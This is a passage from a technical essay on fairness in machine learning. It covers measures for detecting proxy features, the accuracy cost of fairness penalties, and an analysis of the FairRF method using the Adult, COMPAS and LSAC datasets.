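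Mutual information also handles categories that have no natural order, such as occupation, without needing a separate yes/no column for each one. The figures that Weerts and colleagues report for Adult imply that the relationship feature removes about 43% of the uncertainty about sex, marital status 18%, occupation 16% and education less than 1%.

Mutual information is still an average over everyone, so it does not solve the problem of rare values. In Sharma's experiment, the rare yes/no feature removed only 3% of the uncertainty about membership, against 63% for the smooth one. In Adult, being born in the United States had higher mutual information with the category "Asian-Pacific Islander" than being born in China, India or Vietnam, because so many more people were born in the United States.

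For features that vary continuously, mutual information is also hard to estimate, because it requires the full probability distribution. The *Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion*, or HSIC, avoids this by comparing pairs of people. A function called a kernel gives each pair a similarity score on the feature and another on S. HSIC is large when people who are similar on the feature also tend to be similar on S. For n people,

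$$\mathrm{HSIC}(f,S)=\frac{\mathrm{tr}(K_f\,H\,K_S\,H)}{(n-1)^2}$$

where K<sub>f</sub> and K<sub>S</sub> are n × n tables of the similarity scores, H subtracts the row and column averages, and tr adds up the diagonal.

For the working-hours example, choose a kernel that scores people with equal hours 1, people 20 hours apart 0.37 and people 40 hours apart 0.02. The average similarity is then 0.51 between two members, 1 between two non-members and 0.37 between a member and a non-member. With equal groups coded 0 and 1, and products of these codes as the kernel for S, HSIC is approximately

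$$\frac{0.51+1-2\times0.37}{16}=0.05$$

It would be zero if hours had the same distribution in both groups. But with a *linear* kernel, which multiplies the two people's values, HSIC is essentially the squared covariance, so it misses this example just as correlation does.

Pelegrina, Couceiro and Duarte (2023), in *A Statistical Approach to Detect Sensitive Features in a Group Fairness Setting*, based their detection test on NOCCO, a version of HSIC normalised so that scores for different features are comparable. The test measures how strongly a feature depends on the label, not on S. They reason that a model will produce unequal results for groups whose labels differ. Any feature that divides people into groups of ethical concern counts as sensitive if its score is at least the median for all features in the dataset.

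Across four datasets, higher scores went with larger gaps in the error rates and accuracy of a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees). On Adult the test flagged marital status and relationship but not sex, age or race. On COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, it flagged race and age but not sex. On data about Taiwanese credit card customers it flagged nothing.

The result for sex in Adult should make a developer cautious, since men in that dataset are almost three times as likely as women to have a high income. The result is partly due to the cut-off, which is a median and so depends on which other features are in the dataset. The median was 0.064 in Adult but 0.28 in the Taiwanese data, which contain many payment records that predict default well.

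The kernel makes little difference here either. A feature with two values produces only two levels of similarity, so NOCCO is approximately the squared correlation when the feature and label are both yes/no. For sex and income in Adult, that is 0.21², or about 0.04, which is below the median. Pelegrina and colleagues also obtained consistent results with a linear kernel. Kernel methods can improve on correlation only when at least one variable takes more than two values.

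The title of the journal version, *A statistical approach to detect disparity prone features*, describes more accurately what the test finds. To detect proxies, a developer would have to replace the label with S. Xing, Liu and colleagues (2021) use a kernel measure this way in *Fairness-Aware Unsupervised Feature Selection*. Their method chooses a set of features that preserves as much of the information in the full data as possible while depending as little as possible on the protected attributes. Because it scores the chosen features as a set, it can also account for some combinations.

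### Features that cancel each other out

Even a perfect measure of how much each feature reveals about S would not determine which one to penalise, because features can shift predictions in opposite directions. Suppose a model predicts income from weekly working hours and years of schooling, which are uncorrelated with each other. S is 1 for men and 0 for women. All variables except S are standardised, and covariances with S are divided by the standard deviation of S.

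| | Correlation with S | Correlation with the label |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Schooling | −0.5 | 0.3 |

Since the features are uncorrelated, the best linear prediction weights each by its correlation with the label: 0.5 × hours + 0.3 × schooling. The prediction's covariance with S is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.3 × (−0.5) = 0.20 − 0.15 = 0.05. Men's longer hours raise their predictions, but women's longer schooling offsets most of this effect.

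A developer who follows the ranking penalises schooling, which has the larger correlation in absolute terms. A strong penalty reduces its weight to zero and removes the compensation:

| Penalty on | Weight of hours | Weight of schooling | Covariance with S | Share of label variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 34% |
| Schooling | 0.50 | 0 | 0.20 | 25% |
| Hours | 0 | 0.30 | −0.15 | 9% |
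| S itself | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0 | 33% |

Penalising schooling quadruples the covariance and makes the predictions less accurate. Penalising hours is no better, because it creates a large gap in favour of women. A penalty on S itself barely reduces accuracy. It does this by *increasing* the weight of schooling, which the ranking would restrict.

Real models can contain much larger offsets than this. In the crime model of Yeom and colleagues, one combination of inputs had a correlation of 0.63 with racial composition and 14.5 times the variance of the final predictions, but the rest of the model cancelled most of its effect. Removing part of such a combination could shift the predictions in either direction, and the direction can't be predicted from the ranking.

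Retraining the model without one feature shows whether removing that feature reduces the disparity. Most of the practitioners Black and colleagues interviewed named this "drop-one" analysis as their main way to reduce disparities. In the example, it would immediately show that schooling should stay. It is less useful for near-duplicates and combinations of features, since the model can replace the missing feature with others, and several interviewees considered the method outdated for complex models.

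### When a penalty makes an irrelevant feature matter

In the table above, penalising S increased the model's reliance on a feature correlated with S. Lipton and colleagues show that this can happen even with a feature that does not affect the outcome. They simulated a company that had always hired on work experience alone. The men had 11 years of experience on average and the women 5, so the company had hired far more men. The data also recorded hair length, which was greater among women.

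An ordinary model trained on these records used only experience. A fairness method that limits the correlation between the predictions and sex, without making sex an input, almost equalised the hiring rates of men and women, but it did so by rewarding long hair. The resulting model rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience whom the company would have hired before, and it accepted some long-haired men who previously had too little experience to be hired.

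The distributions used in the simulation imply absolute correlations with sex of about 0.60 for hair length and 0.49 for experience. Ranking features by this correlation would therefore put hair length first, even though the ordinary model ignores it and all the disparity comes from experience. For a linear score based on experience, penalising hair length would reduce the covariance with sex only from 0.49 to 0.31. The model would again do this by adding a bonus for long hair, to cancel the association between long hair and less experience. Dropping hair length would prevent the bonus but leave the original disparity unchanged.

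Lipton and colleagues found the same pattern in about 9,000 real applications to a master's programme in computer science. Admission rates for men and women were nearly equal, so they introduced bias by changing the labels of a quarter of the admitted women to rejections. The other features predicted sex only weakly (an AUC of 0.59). Still, when they applied the fairness method, 43 applicants in the test data lost their places, including five women whose other features resembled those of male applicants.

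The researchers prefer instead to use sex openly and set a separate admission threshold for each group, which keeps the order of applicants within each group intact. At the same accuracy, this raised women's admission rate to 78.3% of men's, compared with 77.6% under the fairness method and 71.4% with no correction. Giving up less than one percentage point of accuracy made the rates practically equal. Lenders who keep sex out of their models for legal reasons could not do this. But Lipton and colleagues point out that methods that hide sex from the finished model create a perverse incentive, because a developer can improve their results by adding features that predict only sex.

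### The ranking as a first screen

The ranking is still useful. A high correlation with S is good evidence that a feature is a proxy, and computing it takes seconds and requires no trained model. In Adult, the ranking puts "Husband" and marital status near the top, where most people would expect them. In the crime data, the most predictive single input explained 73% of the variance in racial composition, so a developer who looked only at individual correlations would have noticed most of the problem.

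A simple ranking of 12 features also limits false alarms, because it involves only 12 comparisons. Weerts and colleagues caution that a search through every combination of features and every small subgroup will find some strong associations by chance. All 23 people in Adult who were born in Laos are recorded as Asian-Pacific Islander, but 23 people are too few to support a general rule.

The main weakness of a feature's correlation with S is that a low value proves very little. Before clearing a feature, a developer with an audit sample can count group members at each of its values to find rare indicators and curved relationships, and can test how well all the inputs together predict S. After applying a penalty, the developer should measure the covariance between the new predictions and S, since only this shows whether the penalty removed an offset. A high correlation is a good reason to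 put a feature on the lenders' yellow list for further review, but a low one is not enough to put it on the green list.

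## How correlation with the label sets the accuracy cost

Checking the new predictions shows a developer what a penalty achieved, but not in advance how much accuracy it will lose. In linear models, a feature's correlation with the label reliably indicates how much accuracy is lost when a penalty removes all of the feature's covariance with the predictions, but not when the penalty is mild. This follows from a textbook regression calculation, not from a published fairness study. *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (2024) works through a related linear example, splitting the lost accuracy between the sensitive attribute's direct effect on the outcome and its effect through another variable.

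### The cost of a full penalty

Suppose the label Y, the sensitive attribute S and all the features have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the model predicts Y with a weighted sum of the features. Let Ŷ* be the most accurate prediction of this kind, which ordinary least squares finds. Its errors are uncorrelated with every feature, since otherwise a change in the weights would reduce them. Any other weighted sum Ŷ therefore has a mean squared error of

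$$E(Y-\hat Y)^2=E(Y-\hat Y^*)^2+E(\hat Y-\hat Y^*)^2$$

The last term, the accuracy cost, is the average squared change in people's predictions. It also equals the fall in R²<sub>Y</sub>, the share of the label's variance that the predictions explain, because the label has a variance of 1.

Now let a penalty force the predictions to be uncorrelated with feature j. The covariance it has to remove equals ρ<sub>j,Y</sub>, the feature's correlation with the label, because the errors of Ŷ* contribute nothing to it. The smallest change that does this is to subtract the feature multiplied by that correlation:

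$$\hat Y=\hat Y^*-\rho_{j,Y}\,f_j$$

A full penalty on feature j lowers R²<sub>Y</sub> by ρ<sub>j,Y</sub>² and changes the covariance between the predictions and S by −ρ<sub>j,Y</sub> ρ<sub>j,S</sub>. So the label correlation sets both how much accuracy is lost and the most covariance that the penalty can remove. This holds even if the features are correlated with each other, as long as the developer penalises only one of them.

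Marital status in Adult has a correlation of 0.44 with the label and 0.43 with sex. In a linear model, a full penalty on it would reduce the share of the label's variance that the model explains by 0.44² = 0.19, and would shift the predictions' covariance with sex by 0.44 × 0.43 = 0.19. This shift is large because the correlation between sex and recorded income is only 0.21.

### The cost of a mild penalty

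A milder penalty subtracts a smaller multiple of the feature, t. This costs t² and removes tρ<sub>j,S</sub> of covariance with S, assuming that the feature contributes to the group difference instead of offsetting it. To remove an amount D, the multiple t has to be D/ρ<sub>j,S</sub>, so

$$\text{cost}=\frac{D^2}{\rho_{j,S}^2}\qquad\text{for } D\le|\rho_{j,Y}\,\rho_{j,S}|$$

The label correlation appears only in the ceiling on D. Below the ceiling, the cost depends entirely on how closely the feature tracks S.

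If training minimises the squared error plus a penalty weight w times the absolute covariance between the predictions and the feature, it subtracts w/2 times the feature from the predictions, regardless of the feature's correlation with the label. Once the covariance reaches zero, increasing w has no further effect.

Take a feature A that is strongly correlated with both S and the label, and a feature B that is moderately correlated with S and barely correlated with the label:

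| | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with S | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Correlation with the label | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Cost of a full penalty (fall in R²<sub>Y</sub>) | 0.25 | 0.0025 |
| Covariance with S removed by a full penalty | 0.30 | 0.015 |
| Cost of removing 0.01 of covariance with S | 0.0003 | 0.0011 |

For the same reduction in covariance, penalising B lowers accuracy four times as much as penalising A. A full penalty on B lowers accuracy only a hundredth as much as a full penalty on A, and about a fifth as much per unit of covariance removed. This is because it removes much less covariance, and the accuracy loss grows with the square of the reduction. Penalising features with a weak label correlation loses little accuracy largely because there is little covariance to remove.

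### Penalising the sensitive attribute directly

A developer who has S can lose less accuracy by penalising S than by penalising any single feature. A penalty on S subtracts a multiple of the best linear prediction of S based on all the features. If the features explain a share R²<sub>S</sub> of the variance in S, removing D reduces accuracy by D²/R²<sub>S</sub>. All the features together explain at least as much of S as any one of them, so penalising S never reduces accuracy more than penalising a single feature.

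If A and B are uncorrelated and are the model's only inputs, R²<sub>S</sub> is 0.36 + 0.09 = 0.45, and removing 0.01 of the covariance with S lowers R²<sub>Y</sub> by 0.0002. Removing all 0.315 of the covariance lowers R²<sub>Y</sub> by 0.22, from an initial 0.2525. Full penalties on both features would reduce R²<sub>Y</sub> to zero, and the model would predict the same value for everyone.

In the Adult dataset, "Husband" and "Wife" explain about 38% of the variance in sex. A full penalty on marital status produces a shift of 0.19. Penalising sex instead would therefore produce a shift of at most 0.19²/0.38, or just under 0.10, which is about half as large.

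The calculation also says how to weight several features when S is missing from the training data. The cheapest combination subtracts each feature in proportion to its coefficient in a regression of S on all of them. For uncorrelated features, these coefficients are simply the correlations with S, so A should get twice the weight of B. The label correlation plays no part until one of the features reaches its ceiling. This counts against the compromise of scoring features by their correlation with S minus their correlation with Y. That score is 0.10 for A and 0.25 for B, so it puts the less efficient feature first. (The rule assumes that every feature pushes the predictions in the same direction. A penalty can't increase the model's reliance on a feature that offsets the others.)

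Generali Lince and colleagues derive a non-linear counterpart for models that don't receive S at prediction time. Under a squared-distance penalty, their optimal correction moves each person's prediction in proportion to how strongly that person's features indicate one group or the other. It barely changes predictions for people whose features only weakly indicate a group, because changing them would reduce accuracy without reducing the group difference much.

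Some linear methods limit the correlation with S instead of the covariance, so that a model can't meet the limit merely by shrinking the spread of its scores. *Achieving Fairness with a Simple Ridge Penalty* (2021) bounds the share of the explained variance that is due to S. Lin and Booth (2026), in *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, use a similar bound when S is unobserved, after estimating group membership from other features. They also calculate how much R²<sub>Y</sub> falls after residualising.

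### The first steps are the cheapest

Since the cost grows with the square of D, closing half of a gap costs only a quarter as much as closing all of it. Chzhen and Schreuder (2020), in *A minimax framework for quantifying risk-fairness trade-off in regression*, prove that this is not peculiar to linear models. They consider any prediction function that can use S as an input, measure accuracy by squared error, and define unfairness as the squared distance between the groups' distributions of predictions. If a share α of the original unfairness may remain, the lowest possible cost is

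$$(1-\sqrt{\alpha})^2\times\text{(cost of removing all of it)}$$

According to the paper, halving the unfairness has only about 8.5% of the accuracy cost of full parity. This is the same curve as in the linear result, and the figure looks better only because unfairness is measured here as a squared distance. Halving a squared distance reduces the distance itself by only 29%. Halving the distance means setting α to a quarter, and the formula then gives a quarter of the full cost.

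The best partially fair predictor is a weighted average of the ordinary prediction and the fully fair one. In principle, a developer could train those two models and then choose any compromise between them without further training.

### Why dropping a feature is different

This does not apply to deleting a feature. When the developer deletes a feature, the model loses only its unique contribution, meaning what it adds to the other features, whereas under a full penalty the model loses everything that the feature alone could explain, including what it shares with others.

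The difference is greatest for near-copies. Give feature A a twin that has the same correlations with S (0.6) and the label (0.5), and a correlation of 0.98 with A itself:

| | R²<sub>Y</sub> | Covariance with S |
|---|---|---|
| Both features, no penalty | 0.2525 | 0.303 |
| A dropped | 0.25 | 0.300 |
| A fully penalised | 0.0025 | 0.003 |

Dropping A achieves almost nothing, because the model relies on the twin instead. Penalising A suppresses both, because predictions that are uncorrelated with A can hardly be correlated with its near-identical twin. Penalising the twin as well would lose no more than the remaining 0.0025, so the losses from separate penalties can't simply be added up. A developer who removes proxies one at a time and sees that accuracy holds up may conclude that fairness requires little loss of accuracy, when the predictions have barely changed.

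Conversely, deleting a feature can reduce accuracy even if the feature is uncorrelated with the label. Suppose feature C has a correlation of 0.5 with the label, and feature D has none but has a correlation of 0.6 with C. D lets the model subtract irrelevant variation from C, which raises R²<sub>Y</sub> from 0.25 to 0.39. Deleting D loses that gain, but penalising D doesn't reduce accuracy, because the best predictions are already uncorrelated with it.

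Sharma measured how much the AUC of non-linear models falls when features are dropped. In California census data from 2018, removing educational attainment from a model that predicts incomes above $50,000 lowered its AUC only from 0.896 to 0.887. Education predicts income, but other columns such as occupation can supply much of the same information. In artificial data, where Sharma could set how much a proxy helped to predict the label, removing the proxy lowered the AUC by 0.003 to 0.012 at the weak setting and by 0.042 to 0.051 at the strong one.

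Dropping several features at once can be far more expensive, since features that cover for each other then disappear together. Zhao and colleagues found this on Adult, where dropping three related features cost more than twice as much accuracy as penalising them. The differences were larger still on COMPAS, where S is race, and on LSAC, a dataset about law students in which S is sex and the label is passing the bar exam:

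| | Accuracy lost (percentage points) | Demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|
| **COMPAS**, no intervention | – | 0.171 |
| S penalised | 0.7 | 0.122 |
| Three related features penalised | 2.0 | 0.143 |
| Three related features dropped | 8.6 | 0.185 |
| **LSAC**, no intervention | – | 0.016 |
| S penalised | 0.4 | 0.004 |
| Three related features penalised | 0.9 | 0.007 |
| Three related features dropped | 4.2 | 0.015 |

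As the linear calculation predicts, penalising S directly reduced accuracy least, and it also closed more of the gap on all three datasets. Dropping features reduced accuracy a lot on COMPAS, which is not surprising because one of them was an existing score for the risk of reoffending. The comparison with dropping is not quite fair, though, because the penalties were mild enough to leave much of the gap in place, and full penalties could have reduced accuracy much more.

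### Yes/no decisions

Every change in a score affects squared error. If a system only accepts or rejects people, accuracy changes only when a decision flips, and some flips affect it much more than others. Rejecting someone who has a 52% chance of a positive label, instead of accepting them, lowers the chance of a correct decision from 52% to 48%. For someone with a 95% chance, that chance falls from 95% to 5%.

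Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, work out the best classifier under a limit on the demographic parity gap. Let η(x) be the probability of a positive label for a person with features x, and let η<sub>S</sub>(x) be the probability that this person belongs to the favoured group. The classifier accepts the person if

$$\eta(x)>c+\lambda\,(\eta_S(x)-\bar c)$$

where c is the ordinary cut-off, c̄ is a constant and λ sets the strength of the correction. People who probably belong to the favoured group face a higher cut-off and others a lower one. The accuracy cost is the average of |η(x) − c| over the people whose decisions flip, with everyone else counted as zero.

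The loss of accuracy therefore depends on how many people are close to the cut-off and how clearly their features reveal their group. A feature's correlation with the label measures neither, because it is an average over everyone. A feature might correlate strongly with the label because it separates clearly unqualified applicants from clearly qualified ones, yet hardly matter for the borderline cases, where making decisions fairer reduces accuracy only slightly.

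Menon and Williamson also prove that the trade-off curve is convex, so each further step towards parity reduces accuracy by at least as much as the one before. How much the curve bends depends on the data. In one of their examples the features determine the label completely, so every flip loses the same amount of accuracy and the curve is a straight line wherever accuracy is lost. When the probability of a positive label rises gradually, the curve bends because the first flips involve people near the cut-off, where a flip loses little accuracy.

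### A recent measurement across many tasks

*Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the broadest recent evidence. A tabular foundation model is a neural network trained in advance on many tables, so it can make predictions for a new table from labelled examples without further training. The team used adversarial training, which Beutel and colleagues also tried at Google, to train one called FairTFM. They tested it on 120 tasks from US census data, combining five prediction problems, three sensitive attributes (sex, age and race) and eight states, and on 12 tasks from other datasets.

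On the census tasks, the versions of FairTFM were 32% to 75% less unfair and 2% to 11% less accurate than the strongest ordinary foundation model. Accuracy fell as unfairness fell, which fits the theory, but the curve of accuracy against unfairness was nearly straight. The quadratic formula implies that the first reductions in unfairness should barely lower accuracy.

One likely reason is the use of yes/no accuracy, whose trade-off curve can be straight even in theory. Another is that FairTFM uses a deliberately small network, while the model at the accurate end of the curve is much stronger. Part of the 2% to 11% loss in accuracy may therefore come from the smaller network rather than from making the model fairer. In the mildest comparison, which used a moderate penalty, FairTFM was both fairer and more accurate than ordinary logistic regression, which supports this possibility.

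The loss of accuracy also depends heavily on the method, so no property of a single feature is enough to predict it. On the 12 other tasks, an established technique that retrains a model under fairness constraints lowered the AUC of XGBoost, a popular decision-tree method, from 0.803 to about 0.70. FairTFM with a moderate penalty had an AUC of 0.803.

### When data are scarce

The formulas so far assume that the developer knows the true correlations. With 1,000 records, the random error in an estimated correlation is typically about 0.03, so a feature's correlation of 0.05 with the label is hard to distinguish from zero.

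Small samples can also obscure the error caused by a fairness requirement. Chzhen and Schreuder show that, for a linear model with group differences, the best achievable error is roughly the larger of the ordinary estimation error and the error from the fairness requirement. The estimation error is proportional to the number of features plus the number of groups, divided by the number of records. With 50 features, two groups, 1,000 records and three quarters of the label's variance unexplained, it is around 0.04. An error of 0.0025 from a mild fairness requirement would be hard to detect next to that, and would start to matter only with much more data.

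### Must fairness cost accuracy at all?

*A Convex Framework for Fair Regression* (2017) states that demanding fairness always reduces accuracy, and compares the size of the loss on six datasets. For a fixed set of features and labels, this is almost true by definition, because the best prediction under a constraint can't be more accurate than the best prediction without it. But models in use are often far from the best available, and in those cases fairness and accuracy can both improve.

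Property taxes in the United States are an example. Local officials estimate what each home is worth, often from sparse data, so their estimates lie too close to the average. Owners of cheap homes then pay too much tax and owners of expensive homes too little. Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, studied 26 million home sales in 2,844 counties. When they added features to simulated assessment models, accuracy usually improved, and gains in accuracy and fairness coincided more than 99% of the time.

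That study considers a tax fair when it is proportional to the home's value, which can conflict with making predictions unrelated to a group. Smith and colleagues show that for models with the same average error, one of their fairness measures improves by half the sum of the increase in the predictions' variance and the decrease in their mean squared error. A full penalty on a feature lowers the variance by ρ<sub>j,Y</sub>² and raises the mean squared error by the same amount, so by this measure it makes the tax less fair by ρ<sub>j,Y</sub>². A feature such as neighbourhood income could easily help make the tax proportional while also looking like a proxy for race.

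*The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) considers two requirements: that features have the same distribution in both groups, and that they have the same distribution in both groups among people with the same label. The combined violation must be at least the difference between the groups' rates of positive labels, multiplied by how well the features separate positive from negative labels. In the Adult dataset, the rates differ by 0.20, so no informative set of features can meet both requirements.

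If a feature is equally informative for men and women, so that only the label affects its distribution, its correlation with sex equals its correlation with the label times the correlation between sex and the label. For marital status in Adult, that would be 0.44 × 0.21 = 0.09. The actual correlation is 0.43, so most of the association between marital status and sex is not explained by recorded income.

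Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, show that lost accuracy can itself be a form of unfairness. They assume calibrated scores, meaning for instance that 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 have a positive label. They then add up two kinds of unfairness: differences in score between groups among people with the same label, and differences in label between groups among people with the same score. With suitable weights, the total always equals

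$$\text{mean squared error}\times\big[P(\text{group}\mid Y=1)-P(\text{group}\mid Y=0)\big]$$

In the first table of invented counts above, men make up 67% of the people with a positive label and 43% of the rest, a difference of 0.24. If an intervention raises the mean squared error from 0.15 to 0.18, total unfairness rises from 0.036 to 0.043. Elzayn and Goldin found the same pattern in experiments on benchmark data. Many fairness methods mostly exchanged one kind of unfairness for another, and those that reduced accuracy tended to increase the total.

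That total does not include demographic parity, and opposite differences can cancel out within it. A developer may still decide that closing the parity gap justifies the loss of accuracy, particularly if the labels are suspect. But that loss affects both the lender's shareholders and applicants whose scores now differ more from those of equally creditworthy people in the other group.

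## Learning the penalty weights from the data: the FairRF method

The most efficient penalty weights follow the coefficients in a regression of S on the features, but a developer without data on S cannot run that regression. Zhao and colleagues designed FairRF ("Fairness with Related Features") for this situation. (An unrelated method, described in *FairRF* (2026), has the same name.) Zhao and colleagues' method adjusts the penalty weights during training, but it bases them on how strongly each feature correlates with the predictions rather than with S, which favours features that barely predict the label.

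### The training procedure

The developer starts by listing the *related features*, which domain knowledge suggests are correlated with S. Training then proceeds as follows:

1. Train the model on the prediction loss alone, and set each of the K penalty weights to 1/K.
2. Add the penalty and train for several more steps, keeping the weights fixed.
3. Measure each related feature's covariance with the new predictions and recalculate the weights.
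4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the model stops changing.

The initial training produces a working model for the penalty to correct. At the start, the predictions are nearly random, so their covariances with the features would mostly be noise.

Let R<sub>j</sub> be the absolute covariance between feature j and the predictions. FairRF adds one term to the penalised objective given earlier, and minimises

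$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(y_i,\hat y_i)\;+\;\eta\sum_{j=1}^{K}\lambda_jR_j\;+\;\beta\sum_{j=1}^{K}\lambda_j^2$$

over both the model's parameters and the weights λ<sub>j</sub>, which can't be negative and must add up to 1. The last term is there to spread the weights out. Without it, the objective would be smallest when the entire weight was on the feature with the lowest covariance, and the penalty would ignore all the others.

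### The weight rule

For a given model, the best weights have an exact formula:

$$\lambda_j=\max\left(0,\;\frac{-v-R_j}{2\beta}\right)$$

A feature gets no weight if its covariance with the predictions is above the cut-off −v. Otherwise, its weight is proportional to the distance of its covariance below −v. Since the weights must add up to 1, these distances must add up to 2β, which determines v.

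Take three features with covariances of 0.02, 0.10 and 0.40. If β is 0.2, the distances must add up to 0.4. A cut-off of 0.26 achieves this, because 0.24 + 0.16 = 0.40 and the third feature is above the cut-off. If β is 1, the cut-off is 0.84 and all three features get some weight:

| Covariance with the predictions | Weight if β = 0.2 | Weight if β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
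| 0.40 | 0 | 0.22 |

A larger β makes the weights more equal, but the order never changes. The feature with the lowest covariance always gets the most weight.

Two details matter when reimplementing the method. Zhao and colleagues define R as a sum over all training records, whereas the example uses an average. With thousands of records, a sum would be so much larger than β that nearly all the weight could go to one feature, so a published value of β is meaningful only if the scale of R is also known. Their weight update also omits η, which is equivalent to replacing β with ηβ in the objective.

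### Why weak predictors get the most weight

The sensitive attribute S does not appear anywhere in the rule. The label does, indirectly. In a fully trained linear or logistic regression, each feature has the same covariance with the predictions as with the label. This should also be roughly true of a well-trained neural network. When FairRF first recalculates the weights, it is therefore ranking the features by their covariance with the label, lowest first. (Units matter here too: recording a feature in smaller units would reduce its weight.)

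Later updates tend to reinforce this ranking. In the example with β = 0.2, the next round of training reduces the covariances of the two penalised features. If they fall to zero, the cut-off becomes 0.20 and the weights become 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The third feature then gets weight only if its covariance falls from 0.40 to below 0.20, which can happen if it is closely correlated with the other two.

Feature A from the discussion of accuracy loss has correlations of 0.6 with S and 0.5 with the label, and feature B has correlations of 0.3 and 0.05. The weighting that loses the least accuracy gives A twice the weight of B, but with β = 0.2, FairRF initially puts all the weight on B.

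This behaviour follows from minimising the objective over the weights, because the penalty is smallest when the weight is on features that the model hardly uses. A developer could instead choose the weights that maximise the penalty, which would target the features with the highest covariance but could reduce accuracy a lot.

### Results on three datasets

Zhao and colleagues tested FairRF on 45,221 records from Adult, 11,750 from COMPAS and 65,307 from LSAC. They used half of each dataset for training, a fifth for choosing the settings and the rest for testing. The model was a small neural network with hidden layers of 64 and 32 units, and each result is an average over five runs:

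| | Plain model | FairRF | Related features dropped | S penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Adult**: accuracy | 85.6% | 83.2% | 80.1% | 84.5% |
| Equal opportunity gap | 0.046 | 0.025 | 0.124 | 0.040 |
| Demographic parity gap | 0.089 | 0.066 | 0.071 | 0.058 |
| **COMPAS**: accuracy | 68.1% | 66.1% | 59.5% | 67.4% |
| Equal opportunity gap | 0.242 | 0.166 | 0.205 | 0.154 |
| Demographic parity gap | 0.171 | 0.143 | 0.185 | 0.122 |
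| **LSAC**: accuracy | 80.5% | 79.6% | 76.3% | 80.1% |
| Equal opportunity gap | 0.042 | 0.023 | 0.037 | 0.014 |
| Demographic parity gap | 0.016 | 0.007 | 0.015 | 0.004 |

FairRF reduced both the demographic parity gap and the equal opportunity gap on all three datasets. It reduced the demographic parity gap by 57% to 75% as much as penalising S did, but lost two to three times as much accuracy. On Adult, it produced a smaller equal opportunity gap than the penalty on sex. That penalty targets demographic parity, so it won't necessarily give the smallest equal opportunity gap.

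The drop in accuracy on Adult is larger than it looks. About 75% of the people in the dataset have incomes below the threshold, so a model that predicted a low income for everyone would already be about 75% accurate. FairRF lost nearly a quarter of the plain model's advantage over that baseline, and dropping the features lost half.

FairRF produced similar gains with simpler models. For the linear model on Adult, it reduced the demographic parity gap from 0.125 to 0.072, while accuracy fell from 83.2% to 81.5%. For a support vector machine, another standard classifier, it reduced the gap from 0.117 to 0.056 with no loss of accuracy, but that model was only 77.5% accurate to begin with.

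The team used domain knowledge to choose the related features, and some of the choices are surprising. For COMPAS, they used the defendant's sex, which prison statistics link to race, and two versions of an existing risk score in which journalists had found racial bias. For LSAC, they used race, year and residence to stand in for sex. For Adult, they used age, relationship and marital status, although age has a correlation of only 0.05 with sex in their data.

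Choosing η and β is a bigger problem in practice. Zhao and colleagues picked them by trying many combinations on the validation records. For their study of the learned weights, they looked for settings that achieved fairness without a significant loss of accuracy. Checking fairness presumably requires data on S, which the method's intended users don't have. Guessing the settings is risky, because the paper also reports that accuracy on Adult can fall sharply once η exceeds a certain level.

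### Do the choice of features and the learned weights matter?

The team also varied parts of the method to see which ones mattered:

| | Adult: accuracy | Equal opportunity gap | Demographic parity gap | COMPAS: accuracy | Equal opportunity gap | Demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 85.6% | 0.046 | 0.089 | 68.1% | 0.242 | 0.171 |
| FairRF | 83.2% | 0.025 | 0.066 | 66.1% | 0.166 | 0.143 |
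| Equal, fixed weights | 82.2% | 0.065 | 0.057 | 63.1% | 0.256 | 0.159 |
| Best single feature only | 83.0% | 0.029 | 0.067 | 64.8% | 0.183 | 0.164 |
| One related feature replaced by an unrelated one | 83.4% | 0.030 | 0.068 | 65.3% | 0.219 | 0.154 |
| All features penalised | 83.5% | 0.035 | 0.068 | 65.1% | 0.235 | 0.168 |
| Random features | 83.0% | 0.041 | 0.057 | 63.7% | 0.226 | 0.161 |

Learning the weights increased accuracy on both datasets but improved fairness consistently only on COMPAS. On Adult, equal weights reduced the demographic parity gap to 0.057, about the same as penalising sex itself, but raised the equal opportunity gap to 0.065, which is worse than the plain model's. This fits the weight rule, because equal weights put two thirds of the penalty on relationship and marital status, which are strongly correlated with both sex and income, while learned weights would tend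 to move the penalty towards age.

The result for random features is harder to reconcile with the reasoning behind FairRF. On Adult, penalising randomly chosen features gave a smaller demographic parity gap than penalising the features chosen by domain knowledge (0.057 against 0.066), but a larger equal opportunity gap (0.041 against 0.025). The random-feature figures are averages over five sets of three features.

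There are at least two possible explanations. If the sets came from all 12 features in the data, each had a 45% chance of including relationship or marital status, so some of the random sets probably contained strong proxies. The penalty may also have moved the model's scores closer together. The published gaps compare average scores, so moving every score a quarter of the way towards the overall average would reduce the demographic parity gap from 0.089 to 0.067 without changing anyone's rank. This can't be the whole explanation, because it would reduce both gaps by the same proportion, and the random features reduced one by 36% and the other by 11%. Measuring gaps in yes/no decisions would help to show how much of the improvement was real.

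On COMPAS, the chosen features clearly did better than random ones on all three measures. The evidence that domain knowledge helps is therefore good on COMPAS but mixed on the other dataset.

### The weights that FairRF learned

Zhao and colleagues also examined the weights themselves, using a separate set of four features for each dataset. They calculated each feature's correlation with the label and with S, which FairRF never uses. The last column below is the product of the two correlations, which in a linear model is the most covariance with S that a penalty on the feature can remove:

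| | Correlation with the label | Correlation with S | Learned weight | Removable covariance with S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Adult**: Age | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.005 |
| Work class | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.49 | 0.015 |
| Education | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.011 |
| Relation | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0 | 0.24 |
| **COMPAS**: Duration | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.006 |
| Sex | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.008 |
| Decile | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
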